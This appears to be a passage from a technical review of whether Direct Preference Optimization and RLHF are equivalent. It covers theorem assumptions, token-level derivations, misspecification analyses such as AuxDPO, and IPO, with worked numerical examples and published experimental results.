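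- Every optimization is exact. The reward model and DPO both reach the lowest possible loss, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the fitted reward.
- Each optimum is unique. Where it isn't, the argument applies to sets, so the two methods share a set of best solutions.
- For Theorem 2.3, the policy network can express the best policy of all, both with and without the reference model. This is a realizability assumption.
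- β is 1. Swamy and colleagues set it to 1 for simplicity. For another value, the reward models would have to match β times the log-ratios.

They assume nothing about how many comparisons there are or which responses the comparisons cover. This improves on the original derivation, which identifies the policy that is optimal for people's true reward but leaves open what happens with limited data.

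The uniqueness assumption partly limits that generality. As Im and colleagues' example showed, the DPO loss doesn't determine the probability of a response that nobody judged, and any real dataset leaves nearly all possible responses unjudged. If labelers judged a pair only once, there may be no best fit, because widening the gap between the two responses always lowers the loss further. With real data, then, the theorem guarantees at most that RLHF and DPO have the same set of best solutions, and two training runs can still reach different solutions in that set.

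### Where the formula came from

The formula for the optimal policy is much older than DPO and comes from control research. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) described problems in which a controller is penalized for making a system behave differently than it would if left alone. The penalty is the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled behavior, so the uncontrolled system corresponds to the reference model. With this penalty the minimization is convex, and a formula gives the best controls once the optimal value function is known.

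Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, inferred the costs an expert was minimizing from the expert's recorded behavior. Earlier methods repeatedly solved the whole control problem in an inner loop. Dvijotham and Todorov instead fitted the value function to the data by maximum likelihood, then computed the costs from it with an explicit formula. They described this as the first inverse method that never solves the control problem. In a grid-world test, fitting the costs directly gave the same result but took about 20 times as long. DPO saves computation in a similar way, but it learns from comparisons instead of an expert's behavior.

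They also found that fitting values and fitting costs give identical results with a lookup table that has a separate entry for every state, but generally different results with a smaller set of weighted features, because the formula linking values to costs is nonlinear. Swamy and colleagues address the same problem by assuming that rewards and policies express the same functions.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) brings this work together in a framework called control as inference. The framework attaches a yes-or-no variable to each step, recording whether the action was optimal, and sets the probability of "yes" to $e^{r}$. (Rewards must then be zero or below, which can be ensured by subtracting a constant.) By Bayes' rule, given that every step was optimal, the probability of each course of action is proportional to its original probability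 times the exponential of its total reward. This is the formula for $\pi^*$ with β equal to 1.

The calculation is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, conditioning on success makes the agent act as though it will be lucky, and Levine uses an approximation that removes this bias. The calculation is exact for text generation, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. In 2019, *Advantage-Weighted Regression* derived an optimum of the same form and used it to train policies by supervised regression.

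*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applied the idea to language models a year before DPO. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and updating the prior on the evidence gives the posterior, $\pi^*$. RLHF approximates this posterior by variational inference, which searches a family of distributions for the one closest to a target. The mathematics is standard, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which repeats the proof, describes it as the same one that justifies variational inference in general.

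Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the top-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In practice, too, models degenerate under reinforcement learning without the penalty, while some methods that move a model toward a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They therefore credit the success of RLHF to the target distribution and separate choosing a target from approximating it. PPO can approximate the target, and so can generating many responses and discarding the unacceptable ones. In these terms, DPO and RLHF have the same target and differ only in how they approximate it.

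But Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given. Their argument supports replacing PPO with another way to reach the posterior, and does not address methods that also estimate the reward inside the policy. They also point out that a language model may not be able to represent the posterior exactly. The choice of method then affects the result, because methods that measure closeness differently can produce different approximations.

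*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian reading describes what RLHF approaches as training converges, but that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference model. The penalties raise the reward model's score at a given distance without improving true quality. A run that stops early may never get near $\pi^*$, so DPO could match RLHF's stated goal but not what developers get from RLHF in practice.

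### From whole responses to single tokens

PPO trains token by token, so a derivation for whole responses leaves some doubt that DPO and PPO solve the same problem. Rafailov and colleagues answer that doubt in *From r to Q* by deriving DPO at the token level.

Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token and $s'$ the text after adding it. The value $V^*(s)$ is the best penalized reward obtainable from $s$ onward, and it is zero once the response has ended. For the optimal policy,

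$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

In the three-response example, suppose A is the single token *u*, while B and C both begin with *v* and differ in their second token. The reference model chooses *u* or *v* with equal probability, and after *v* it continues to B 60% of the time and to C 40% of the time. The reward, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, arrives with the last token, and β is 1. The value at the start is $\log Z$, or 1.027, and the value after *v* is $\log(0.6e+0.4e^2)$, or 1.523.

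| Token | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* (completes A) | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| *v* | 0.5 | 0.821 | 0.496 |
| Second token of B | 0.6 | 0.356 | −0.523 |
| Second token of C | 0.4 | 0.644 | 0.477 |

The token *v* has no reward itself, but its log-ratio is positive because it leads to better responses. The log-ratios of the two tokens in C add up to 0.973, the same log-ratio that the whole response had before, so the DPO loss is unchanged.

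Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one in this setting. A Q-function gives the total future reward, net of penalties, available after choosing a particular token. A language model produces a number called a logit for every possible next token and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function. The same function converts optimal Q-values to the optimal policy. Any language model's logits are therefore the optimal Q-function for some reward, and DPO adjusts the logits until that reward fits the comparisons. The result requires both responses to start from the same prompt and run to their end.

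One consequence is that searching for a likely response under a DPO-trained policy should be equivalent to searching for a high-reward response with a separate reward and value function. To test this, researchers trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and applied beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most likely ones. With five beams, GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human-preferred one in the dataset 10–15% more often than with no search, a gain comparable to those reported for search guided by a value function. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and were preferred less often, which the researchers interpreted as over-optimization of the implicit reward. The test is suggestive at best, since a narrow beam can also improve the output of models that were not trained on preferences.

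The token-level derivation shows that DPO can represent the same solutions as a method that trains on tokens, but not that it learns them equally well from the same data. How closely the learned token rewards match the true ones depends on the training data. Rafailov and colleagues call the choice between DPO and a separate reward model "largely an open or empirical question".

### The experiments of 2023

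Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO in the original DPO paper. In their most controlled experiment, they trained GPT-2-large to continue the opening of a movie review so that it came out positive, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preferences and the true reward. They made 22 training runs across several methods, varying how far each method let the policy move, and measured reward and KL divergence after every 100 steps. DPO got the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with versions of PPO trained on the classifier's true scores.

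This result fits the view well. PPO with the true reward has no reward to estimate, so when its policy gets less reward than another at the same divergence, the cause must be its optimization. DPO did better on RLHF's own objective, as one would expect if it were a better way of computing the same thing.

The other experiments used human preferences, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. The same policies then summarized news articles, which neither had been trained on. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%, even though PPO had been trained on extra unlabeled Reddit prompts.

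In a dialogue test, Rafailov and colleagues couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat its base model, so they compared DPO with a method that generates 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well or better. They justified using this method in place of PPO partly by arguing that the two optimize the same reward, so the dialogue result isn't independent evidence that PPO and DPO are equivalent.

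The gap between DPO and PPO on Reddit summaries is small compared with the effect of the judge's instructions. In a direct comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summarized the post better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. Human raters preferred DPO's 58% of the time. The main results used the instructions that mentioned concision because those came closer to human judgments.

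Later work removed some of these limits. By November 2023, Lambert's group had trained a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO. Developers also learned that DPO needs unusually low learning rates. After careful tuning, Swamy and colleagues got much higher scores with it on Reddit summaries than the original paper had reported. DPO could therefore probably do more than the 2023 experiments showed.

But they were a poor guide to how DPO would compare with reinforcement learning. Early evidence from other groups was mixed. In the comparisons that Interconnects reviewed in late 2023, Nvidia found that PPO did slightly better, but used a learning rate that Lambert considered high for DPO. The developers of the Starling model saw no significant gain from a preliminary DPO run, but their starting model had already had a different kind of offline preference training. Lambert now concludes from several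 later, better-controlled studies that DPO and its variants are "a hair behind" reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues find the same pattern across academic, industry and open-source comparisons, and a gap remained in their own experiments even when both methods used the same data, starting model and optimizer.

In 2023, people who held that only the computation changes could say that PPO did worse than DPO because it was poorly optimized. That doesn't explain why reinforcement learning now tends to perform better. Under the theorems, different results mean that some assumption has failed. The reward model and the policy may express different functions, training may stop short of the optimum, or the data may allow many best solutions from which the two methods choose differently. Defenders of the view have to explain which of these is responsible, and why RLHF so often produces the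 better policy by training a separate reward model on the same human judgments.

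## The view that the equivalence fails for real models

The formula for the optimal policy assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses. Theorists call the set of all such policies a tabular policy class, because each policy could be written as a table with a separate entry for every response to every prompt. No language model can set all these entries independently. An 8-billion-parameter model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses to a single prompt, and adjusting a parameter to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others.

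Some researchers conclude that the equivalence between DPO and RLHF fails for real models. On this view, the two methods share an ideal policy, but when a network can't represent that policy, they produce different policies.

### Projection onto the rewards a policy can express

In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) work out what solution DPO reaches when its estimation problem is misspecified, meaning that the true answer lies outside the set of answers the model can express. For example, when a straight line is fitted to a curve, the resulting line depends on where along the curve the measurements were taken, and taking more measurements in the same places doesn't help.

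DPO chooses among implicit rewards. Each setting of the network's weights gives a policy, and each policy has an implicit reward, so a network with $d$ weights can express at most a $d$-dimensional surface of rewards. The space of all rewards has one dimension for every combination of prompt and response, so people's true reward is very unlikely to lie exactly on that surface.

To see which point on the surface DPO chooses, take a pair of responses that people compare $n$ times. Suppose they prefer the first with probability $p$, and the policy's implicit reward predicts probability $q$. On average the pair adds this much to the DPO loss:

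$$n\big[-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)\big]=n\,H(p)+n\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of people's choices, which training can't change, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. So minimizing the DPO loss minimizes the sum of these divergences over all pairs, weighted by each pair's number of comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues call this a weighted projection of the true reward onto the surface.

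If some policy predicts every choice correctly, the sum can reach zero. DPO then finds the right policy, and the weights make no difference as long as people compared enough pairs. If no policy can do this, reducing errors on some pairs means leaving errors on others, and which pairs DPO fits well depends on the number of comparisons.

RLHF also has to compromise when the policy cannot match $\pi^*$, but by a different rule. Its objective equals a constant minus β times the policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$, so given the true reward, it picks the available policy with the smallest divergence, averaged over that policy's own responses. How often people compared each pair does not affect the choice at this stage.

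### An example with three responses

Gopalan and colleagues show how far apart the two compromises can be with a policy that has one adjustable number, θ. It chooses among three responses with probabilities proportional to

$$(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1)$$

Responses 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1.0. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, and lowering θ does the reverse. No value of θ makes both more likely relative to response 3, even though people prefer both to response 3.

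Suppose β is 10 and nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, whose rewards differ by 1. The policy's implicit rewards are 10θ, −10θ and 0, apart from a shared constant, so DPO fits this pair by setting 10θ = 1, or θ = 0.1. The three probabilities become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. The best response is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen to 0.968.

RLHF with the true reward moves the other way. For small θ, the average reward is about 1 − θ/3 and the KL divergence about θ²/3, so the objective is roughly

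$$1-\frac{\theta}{3}-\frac{10\,\theta^2}{3}$$

This is highest at θ = −0.05, where the average reward is about 1.017. In general, RLHF with an accurate reward can't reduce the average reward. Leaving the policy unchanged incurs no penalty, so any policy that does better on the objective must have at least as high an average reward.

Changing only which pairs people compare gives DPO very different results:

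| Training | θ | Average reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.05 | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons 1 against 3 | 0.10 | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons 1 against 2 | −0.05 | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons 2 against 3 | −0.20 | 1.073 | 0.941 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | −0.043 | 1.014 | 1.008 |

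When most comparisons are between responses 2 and 3, DPO gets more reward than RLHF but moves so far from the starting policy that the penalty outweighs the gain. When people compare all pairs equally often, DPO comes close to RLHF.

The example rules out several common explanations for DPO's failures. The comparisons are unlimited, people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and DPO minimizes its loss perfectly. The starting policy also gives every response the same probability, so poor coverage isn't the cause.

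The general theorems in the paper approximate the curved surface of rewards as flat, which is accurate when β is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point. But the failure in this example also occurs at a more typical β of 0.1. With the same lopsided data, DPO would almost always produce response 1, for an average reward of about 1, while RLHF would almost always produce response 2, for an average of about 2.

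### Giving the unreachable part of the reward somewhere to go

Gopalan and colleagues use the same analysis to design a remedy, AuxDPO. It depends on the fact that a limited policy can respond only to some features of the reward. In the example, RLHF's best θ is approximately

$$\theta=\frac{r_1-r_2}{2\beta}$$

The reward of response 3 doesn't appear, and adding the same amount to $r_1$ and $r_2$ changes nothing, so RLHF produces the same policy from the rewards (1, 2, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0). The policy can express the second set as its implicit reward but not the first. The difference between them, (1.5, 1.5, 0), is the part of the reward that the policy can't express. This part has no effect on RLHF, but trying to fit it with DPO distorts the fit to the rest.

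For any policy class, two rewards have the same effect near the starting point if their difference δ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

where the gradient measures how the log-probability of a response would change as training begins to adjust the weights. AuxDPO adds an offset δ to the implicit reward of each response and trains the offsets together with the policy, subject to this condition. In the example, offsets of (1.5, 1.5, 0) let the policy with θ = −0.05 match every preference exactly. Once the fit is exact, it no longer matters which pair people compared most, provided that they compared each pair enough. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO's minimum approaches RLHF's policy as β grows.

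They tested the method by training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and measuring its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering fields such as law and chemistry. The model answered 25.4% of questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Two earlier variants of DPO, IPO and DPOP, reached 31.7% and 32.6%. DPO made the model worse in some subjects, such as history, where it lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 32.6% while AuxDPO raised it to 47.4%. The gap between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller when the training comparisons came from MMLU-Pro itself, with a correct answer preferred to a wrong one. In that test, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

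In another test, the researchers limited how much of the network could change. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when they trained only the last block of the network or a small adapter inside it. This fits the theory, since a more limited policy should suffer more from misspecification.

These results show that AuxDPO can improve on DPO, but not that it does so by imitating RLHF. The language-model experiments compare it only with DPO and DPO's variants. The implementation also differs from the theory. AuxDPO has two offsets for each comparison, and Gopalan and colleagues expect the network to have far more weights than the dataset has comparisons. In that case the gradients for different responses will usually be linearly independent, so the only offsets that satisfy the condition on the dataset are zero. For large models, the implementation replaces the condition with a penalty and adds a step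 to stop the offsets from vanishing. The offsets it learns may therefore help for some reason other than imitating RLHF.

The same count gives a reason to doubt that the projection matters much in practice. The three-response policy has one number to adjust and three pairs to fit, but a network with far more weights than comparisons may be able to fit nearly every comparison in the dataset. DPO then wouldn't have to fit one recorded pair at the expense of another, and its limits would show mainly in the responses that nobody compared.

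### Which method wins under which limitation

RLHF did better in that example because it had the true reward. In practice, it has to learn the reward with a network that has its own limits. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) study both limits together in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, and score each policy on the RLHF objective using people's true reward.

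| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't express it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum, RLHF may fall short |
| **Policy can't express the optimum** | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may fall short | Either can win, but they tie if both networks express the same rewards |

The same example, used twice, shows why the method with the more capable network performs better. There are three responses, two good ones with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The starting policy is uniform and β is 0.1. The best possible policy splits almost all its probability between the two good responses and has a value of about 0.96.

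Suppose first that the policy network represents the bad response as the exact midpoint of the two good ones, so its log-probability is always halfway between theirs. People's preference for the first good response over the bad one pushes DPO to favor the first good response over the second, and their preference for the second good response over the bad one pushes it equally hard the other way. These effects cancel, so DPO leaves the policy uniform, with a value of about 0.67. Changing β or the size of the rewards would not help. RLHF with the true reward almost always produces the same one of the two good responses. Its policy is less varied than the ideal one, but it avoids the bad response and has a value of about 0.89.

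If the midpoint restriction instead applies to the reward model and the policy can be any distribution, the same cancellation makes the reward model score all three responses equally. RLHF then has nothing to optimize and leaves the policy uniform, at 0.67. DPO finds the optimum, at 0.96.

When both the reward model and the policy are too limited, a more expressive reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. In one construction by Shi and colleagues, the reward model can express every reward the policy can, plus one that fits people's choices better. RLHF learns that extra reward, which exaggerates the gap between good and bad responses. The restricted policy then moves too far from the reference model and ends up worse than the one DPO produces.

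The same analysis covers online DPO, in which people judge new responses sampled from the current policy. When the reward model is accurate but the policy is limited, online DPO can get stuck at the same poor solution as ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's. But when the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards and that set excludes the true one, online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO.

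Researchers tested the predictions by training GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters, on safety preferences, using an existing reward model as a stand-in for people's true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model, online DPO did better. Online DPO also did better when they restricted both networks, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model. The experiment shows that such limits can determine which method does better. It doesn't show which limit applies to commercial models, because the models tested were small and the researchers imposed the restrictions deliberately.

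Shi and colleagues argue that a DPO policy is likely to be weaker than a reward model of the same size because it has a more complicated function to learn. The reward model only has to score finished responses, while the policy has to express its reward through the probability of each token. That probability depends on how good the possible continuations are and how likely the reference model is to produce them.

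They also attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original 2023 experiments to a weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat versions of PPO that trained on the true reward.

### When the reward is simpler than the policy

Even when both networks can express the right answer, the one with the simpler function to learn may need fewer comparisons, which matters when data is limited. Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token responses, where $d$ features describe each token.

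The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. The motivation is that a few factors often decide people's preferences, such as price when choosing a phone. The reward for the second token depends on a single feature, but that feature also carries information about the first token, so the value of starting with a given token depends on all $d$ of its features. The reward model can keep the two rewards separate, so it has to learn only $k$ important weights for the first token. The DPO policy has to combine the first token's reward with the value of what follows, so it has to learn $d$ weights.

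They measure error as the average squared mistake in the reward gap between the two responses in a comparison. With $n$ comparisons and ignoring constants, the errors scale as

$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k\log d}{n},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

For 10,000 features of which 10 matter, $k\log d$ is about 92, so the reward model would need roughly a hundredth as many comparisons.

The reward model reaches the lower error only if its training limits it to $k$ features, which requires a search over possible sets of features that quickly becomes impractical. Ordinary reward-model training has no such limit. A faster method that discourages large weights has a weaker guarantee, with an error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ requires on the order of $d^2$ comparisons, or about a billion in this example once logarithmic factors are included.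 With a billion comparisons, the bound for the faster method is about 0.0003 and DPO's is about 0.00001. The theorem therefore establishes an advantage only for the impractical estimator.

The setup is also artificial. The second token in every response repeats the first, and both methods receive the correct weights for the second token in advance. The result proves that a separate reward model can save data even when neither network is misspecified, but not how much data it would save with a real language model.

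Shi and colleagues looked for the effect with GPT-2-large, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. They trained one copy as an explicit reward model and another with DPO, under the same settings. As the number of comparisons fell, the explicit reward model did better than the DPO model at judging both overall quality and safety. This supports the prediction that explicit rewards need less data, although sparsity may not be the reason.

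### Does the optimal policy have to favor the preferred response?

Yang and colleagues give a different reason for the failure. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if RLHF's optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one for every pair in the dataset. RLHF doesn't guarantee this, because the optimal policy's log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β.

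If the reference model's log-odds for the preferred response are −3, the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.5, then RLHF's optimal log-odds are −3 + 1/0.5 = −1. The optimal policy still makes the rejected response about 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one, which violates the condition.

DPO has the same optimum. With a reward gap of 1, people choose the preferred response 73.1% of the time. With many judgments of the pair, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is also 1. At β = 0.5, that gap is half the rise in log-odds from −3, so the log-odds must rise by 2, to −1. Both methods keep the reference model's preference because the penalty is too strong for so small a reward gap. At β = 0.3, the log-odds would be about 0.33 under both methods, and both policies would favor the preferred response.

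Yang and colleagues reach a different conclusion because their proof counts only the judgments that favor the preferred response. To show that the methods differ when the condition fails, they take RLHF's optimal policy, raise the log-odds of that response slightly and show that the DPO loss falls. In the example, raising the log-odds from −1 to 0 reduces the loss on judgments favoring that response from 0.313 to 0.201. But the same change raises the average loss over all judgments from 0.582 to 0.605, because 26.9% of them favored the other response.

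This step of the proof also doesn't use the fact that the condition fails. If the reference log-odds were 0, RLHF's optimum would be 2 and the condition would hold, but raising the log-odds from 2 to 3 would change the loss by the same amounts. The argument would then imply that DPO and RLHF differ even in a case where, by the other half of the theorem, they agree. A later proof in the same paper gives DPO's optimal log-odds as the reference log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β, which is RLHF's formula.

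The paper offers two answers to this kind of objection. One is that the algebra behind DPO works whatever the sign of the optimal log-odds, but the objectives still differ because the DPO loss keeps falling as the log-odds rise and so has no finite optimum. This is true when all judgments of a pair agree, as they must if people judged the pair only once. But a reward model fitted to the same judgments would also widen its reward gap without limit, and RLHF's optimal log-odds would rise with it. The problem comes from having too few judgments and occurs whether or not the reference model favors the rejected response.

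In the other answer, Yang and colleagues concede that RLHF also ends up favoring the rejected response, and they call this the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty. They argue that RLHF makes the trade-off openly, so developers can diagnose it and then adjust β or improve the reward model, whereas DPO "silently optimizes a different objective", with no sign of trouble in the loss curve. This is an argument about monitoring. In the example, DPO's implicit reward ranks the pair correctly by one point while the policy still favors the rejected response, so a developer who checked only the implicit reward would miss the problem. But a rising reward score in RLHF wouldn't reveal it either. Under both methods, the developer can compare the two responses' probabilities directly and lower β.

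The paper does identify an optimization problem. DPO's updates shrink as a pair's implicit reward gap grows, even if the policy still favors the rejected response. At β = 0.1, a pair with reference log-odds of −47 for the preferred response over the rejected one starts with a gradient weight of 0.5, but its weight would fall to about 0.009 by the time the two responses were equally likely. A developer who wants the policy to favor every preferred response may therefore find that training stalls long before the policy does so.

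Such pairs appear to be common. Yang and colleagues find that, for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1, 45.5% of the pairs in their dataset violate the condition and the standard deviation of the reference log-odds is about 47. Much of that spread may have little to do with quality, since longer responses usually have a lower total probability. The rewards also seem to be on the wrong scale for the test. The average reward gap divided by β was 0.20, which implies a gap of 0.02. With that gap, people would choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model.

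Constrained preference optimization (CPO), proposed as a remedy, requires the implicit reward gap to exceed a margin that depends on the reference model's probabilities. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons, compared with 28.9% for DPO. The difference was much larger when the reference model was first deliberately damaged by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. When 20% of the dataset was used for this fine-tuning, CPO's length-adjusted win rate on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, was 27.6%, compared with 17.2% for DPO.

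CPO may well be useful when the reference model is poor. But it comes from adding to the RLHF objective a term that directly rewards the policy for favoring preferred responses. Ordinary RLHF and DPO both lack this term, and the experiments don't include an RLHF policy that avoids the problem. Yang and colleagues therefore demonstrate a limit of the objective that DPO and RLHF share, and a difficulty in optimizing the DPO loss.

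### Reward models are misspecified too

The projection result is a stronger challenge to the equivalence because the two methods have different solutions in that case. Defenders of the equivalence can reply that reward models have limits too. In the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues, RLHF succeeded because it had the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. A reward model that could express only rewards of the form (*c*, −*c*, 0), like the policy's implicit reward, would instead learn (1, −1, 0) from data dominated by comparisons of responses 1 and 3. Reinforcement learning on these rewards would return θ = 0.1, the same policy DPO found.

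This is an instance of the tie that Shi and colleagues prove for networks that can express the same rewards. Misspecification alone therefore doesn't make one method better than the other. Their results differ when one network is more limited than the other, and either method can do worse. The reward model for the largest InstructGPT policy had 6 billion parameters, while the policy had 175 billion. If the smaller network couldn't capture what labelers wanted, RLHF would have passed the reward model's mistakes on to the policy.

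The reward model and the policy usually share most of their architecture, so it isn't obvious which is more limited in a typical project. But RLHF lets developers enlarge the reward model, or restrict it to simple rewards, without changing the policy they intend to deploy. In DPO, the policy network also determines the set of possible rewards, so a developer who needs a richer set has to change the policy or, as AuxDPO does, add something to it that represents reward separately.

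## The view that no reward is needed, explicit or implicit

AuxDPO repairs DPO by allowing rewards that the policy alone cannot express. Other researchers draw the opposite lesson from DPO, that if developers can train a policy directly on comparisons, they may not need to assume any reward behind those comparisons.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that RLHF rests on two approximations. It replaces judgments about pairs of responses with a score for each response, and it relies on a reward model fitted to one set of responses to score the different ones that the policy later produces. DPO avoids the second approximation but keeps the first, because it still fits a Bradley–Terry reward. Azar and colleagues first posted the paper in October 2023, five months after the DPO paper.

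### One objective for RLHF and DPO

Their general objective, ΨPO, starts from preference probabilities instead of rewards. For a given prompt, let $p(y\succ y')$ be the chance that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let μ be the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

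The policy supplies a response, μ supplies an opponent, and Ψ converts the chance of winning into a payoff. Ψ can be any function that never decreases. The formula for the optimal policy has the same form as before, with the average payoff in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]\Big)$$

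RLHF and DPO correspond to one choice of Ψ, the log-odds $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds invert the logistic function and leave the reward gap $r(y)-r(y')$. Averaging this gap over the competing responses $y'$ gives $r(y)$ minus a constant, so maximizing the average under the KL penalty gives the policy that RLHF and DPO are designed to find.

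On this view, maximizing reward is one way of counting wins, and a rather strange one. It counts raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 73% the same as raising it from 99% to 99.6%, because each adds about 1 to the log-odds. Wang and colleagues objected to this steepness near 100% when they proposed flattening high rewards.

### When one response always wins

Azar and colleagues base their main objection on the fact that the log-odds of 100% are infinite. If everyone prefers one response to another, no finite reward gap makes the Bradley–Terry model predict a preference of 100%, so the best fit widens the gap without limit. The optimal policy shifts the log-odds by the gap divided by β, so an infinite gap gives the losing response a probability of zero for any β, and the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy.

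For example, suppose the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 50%, and β is 10, which is a heavy penalty. If 99% of people prefer the first response, the optimal policy produces it 61% of the time. The figure rises to 72% if 99.99% prefer it, and to 100% if everyone does.

Unanimous preferences are common in datasets, even if they are rare in the population, because few people judge each pair. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, there is a 51% chance that three randomly chosen judges will all prefer it. If only one person judges each pair, as in many public datasets, every recorded preference is unanimous. Azar and colleagues tested DPO on three responses with one judgment per pair, where one response won both of its comparisons. At every β they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always produced that response.

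The argument so far applies equally to RLHF, because the best-fitting reward model also widens its reward gaps without limit. But Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids the problem in practice because developers regularize the reward model or stop training it early, so its reward gaps stay finite and the KL penalty keeps working. Underfitting the reward model therefore regularized the policy, and DPO lost this protection when it dropped the reward model.

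This is an argument about practice, and they offer no experiment to support it. DPO can also partly imitate the benefit they attribute to the reward model. If developers stop fitting a reward model when a pair's reward gap reaches 3, the optimal policy shifts the log-odds between the two responses by 3/β. A DPO run that stops when its implicit reward gap reaches 3 shifts them by the same amount. A separate reward model still lets developers decide how closely to fit the comparisons without also deciding how long to train the policy.

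### Identity preference optimization

Azar and colleagues' remedy is to choose a Ψ that stays finite. The simplest is the identity, $\Psi(q)=q$, which gives identity preference optimization (IPO). Each response is then scored by its win rate, the chance that a person prefers it to another drawn from μ. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the optimal policy can't change the odds between two responses by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, however one-sided the judgments are.

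In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, suppose that the reference model also supplies the opponents.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Win rate against the reference model | 0.355 | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| RLHF and DPO, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| IPO, β = 1 | 0.427 | 0.317 | 0.256 |
| RLHF and DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
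| IPO, β = 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.176 | 0.789 |

IPO moves the policy in the same direction but less far, and at β = 0.1 the policy still produces some variety.

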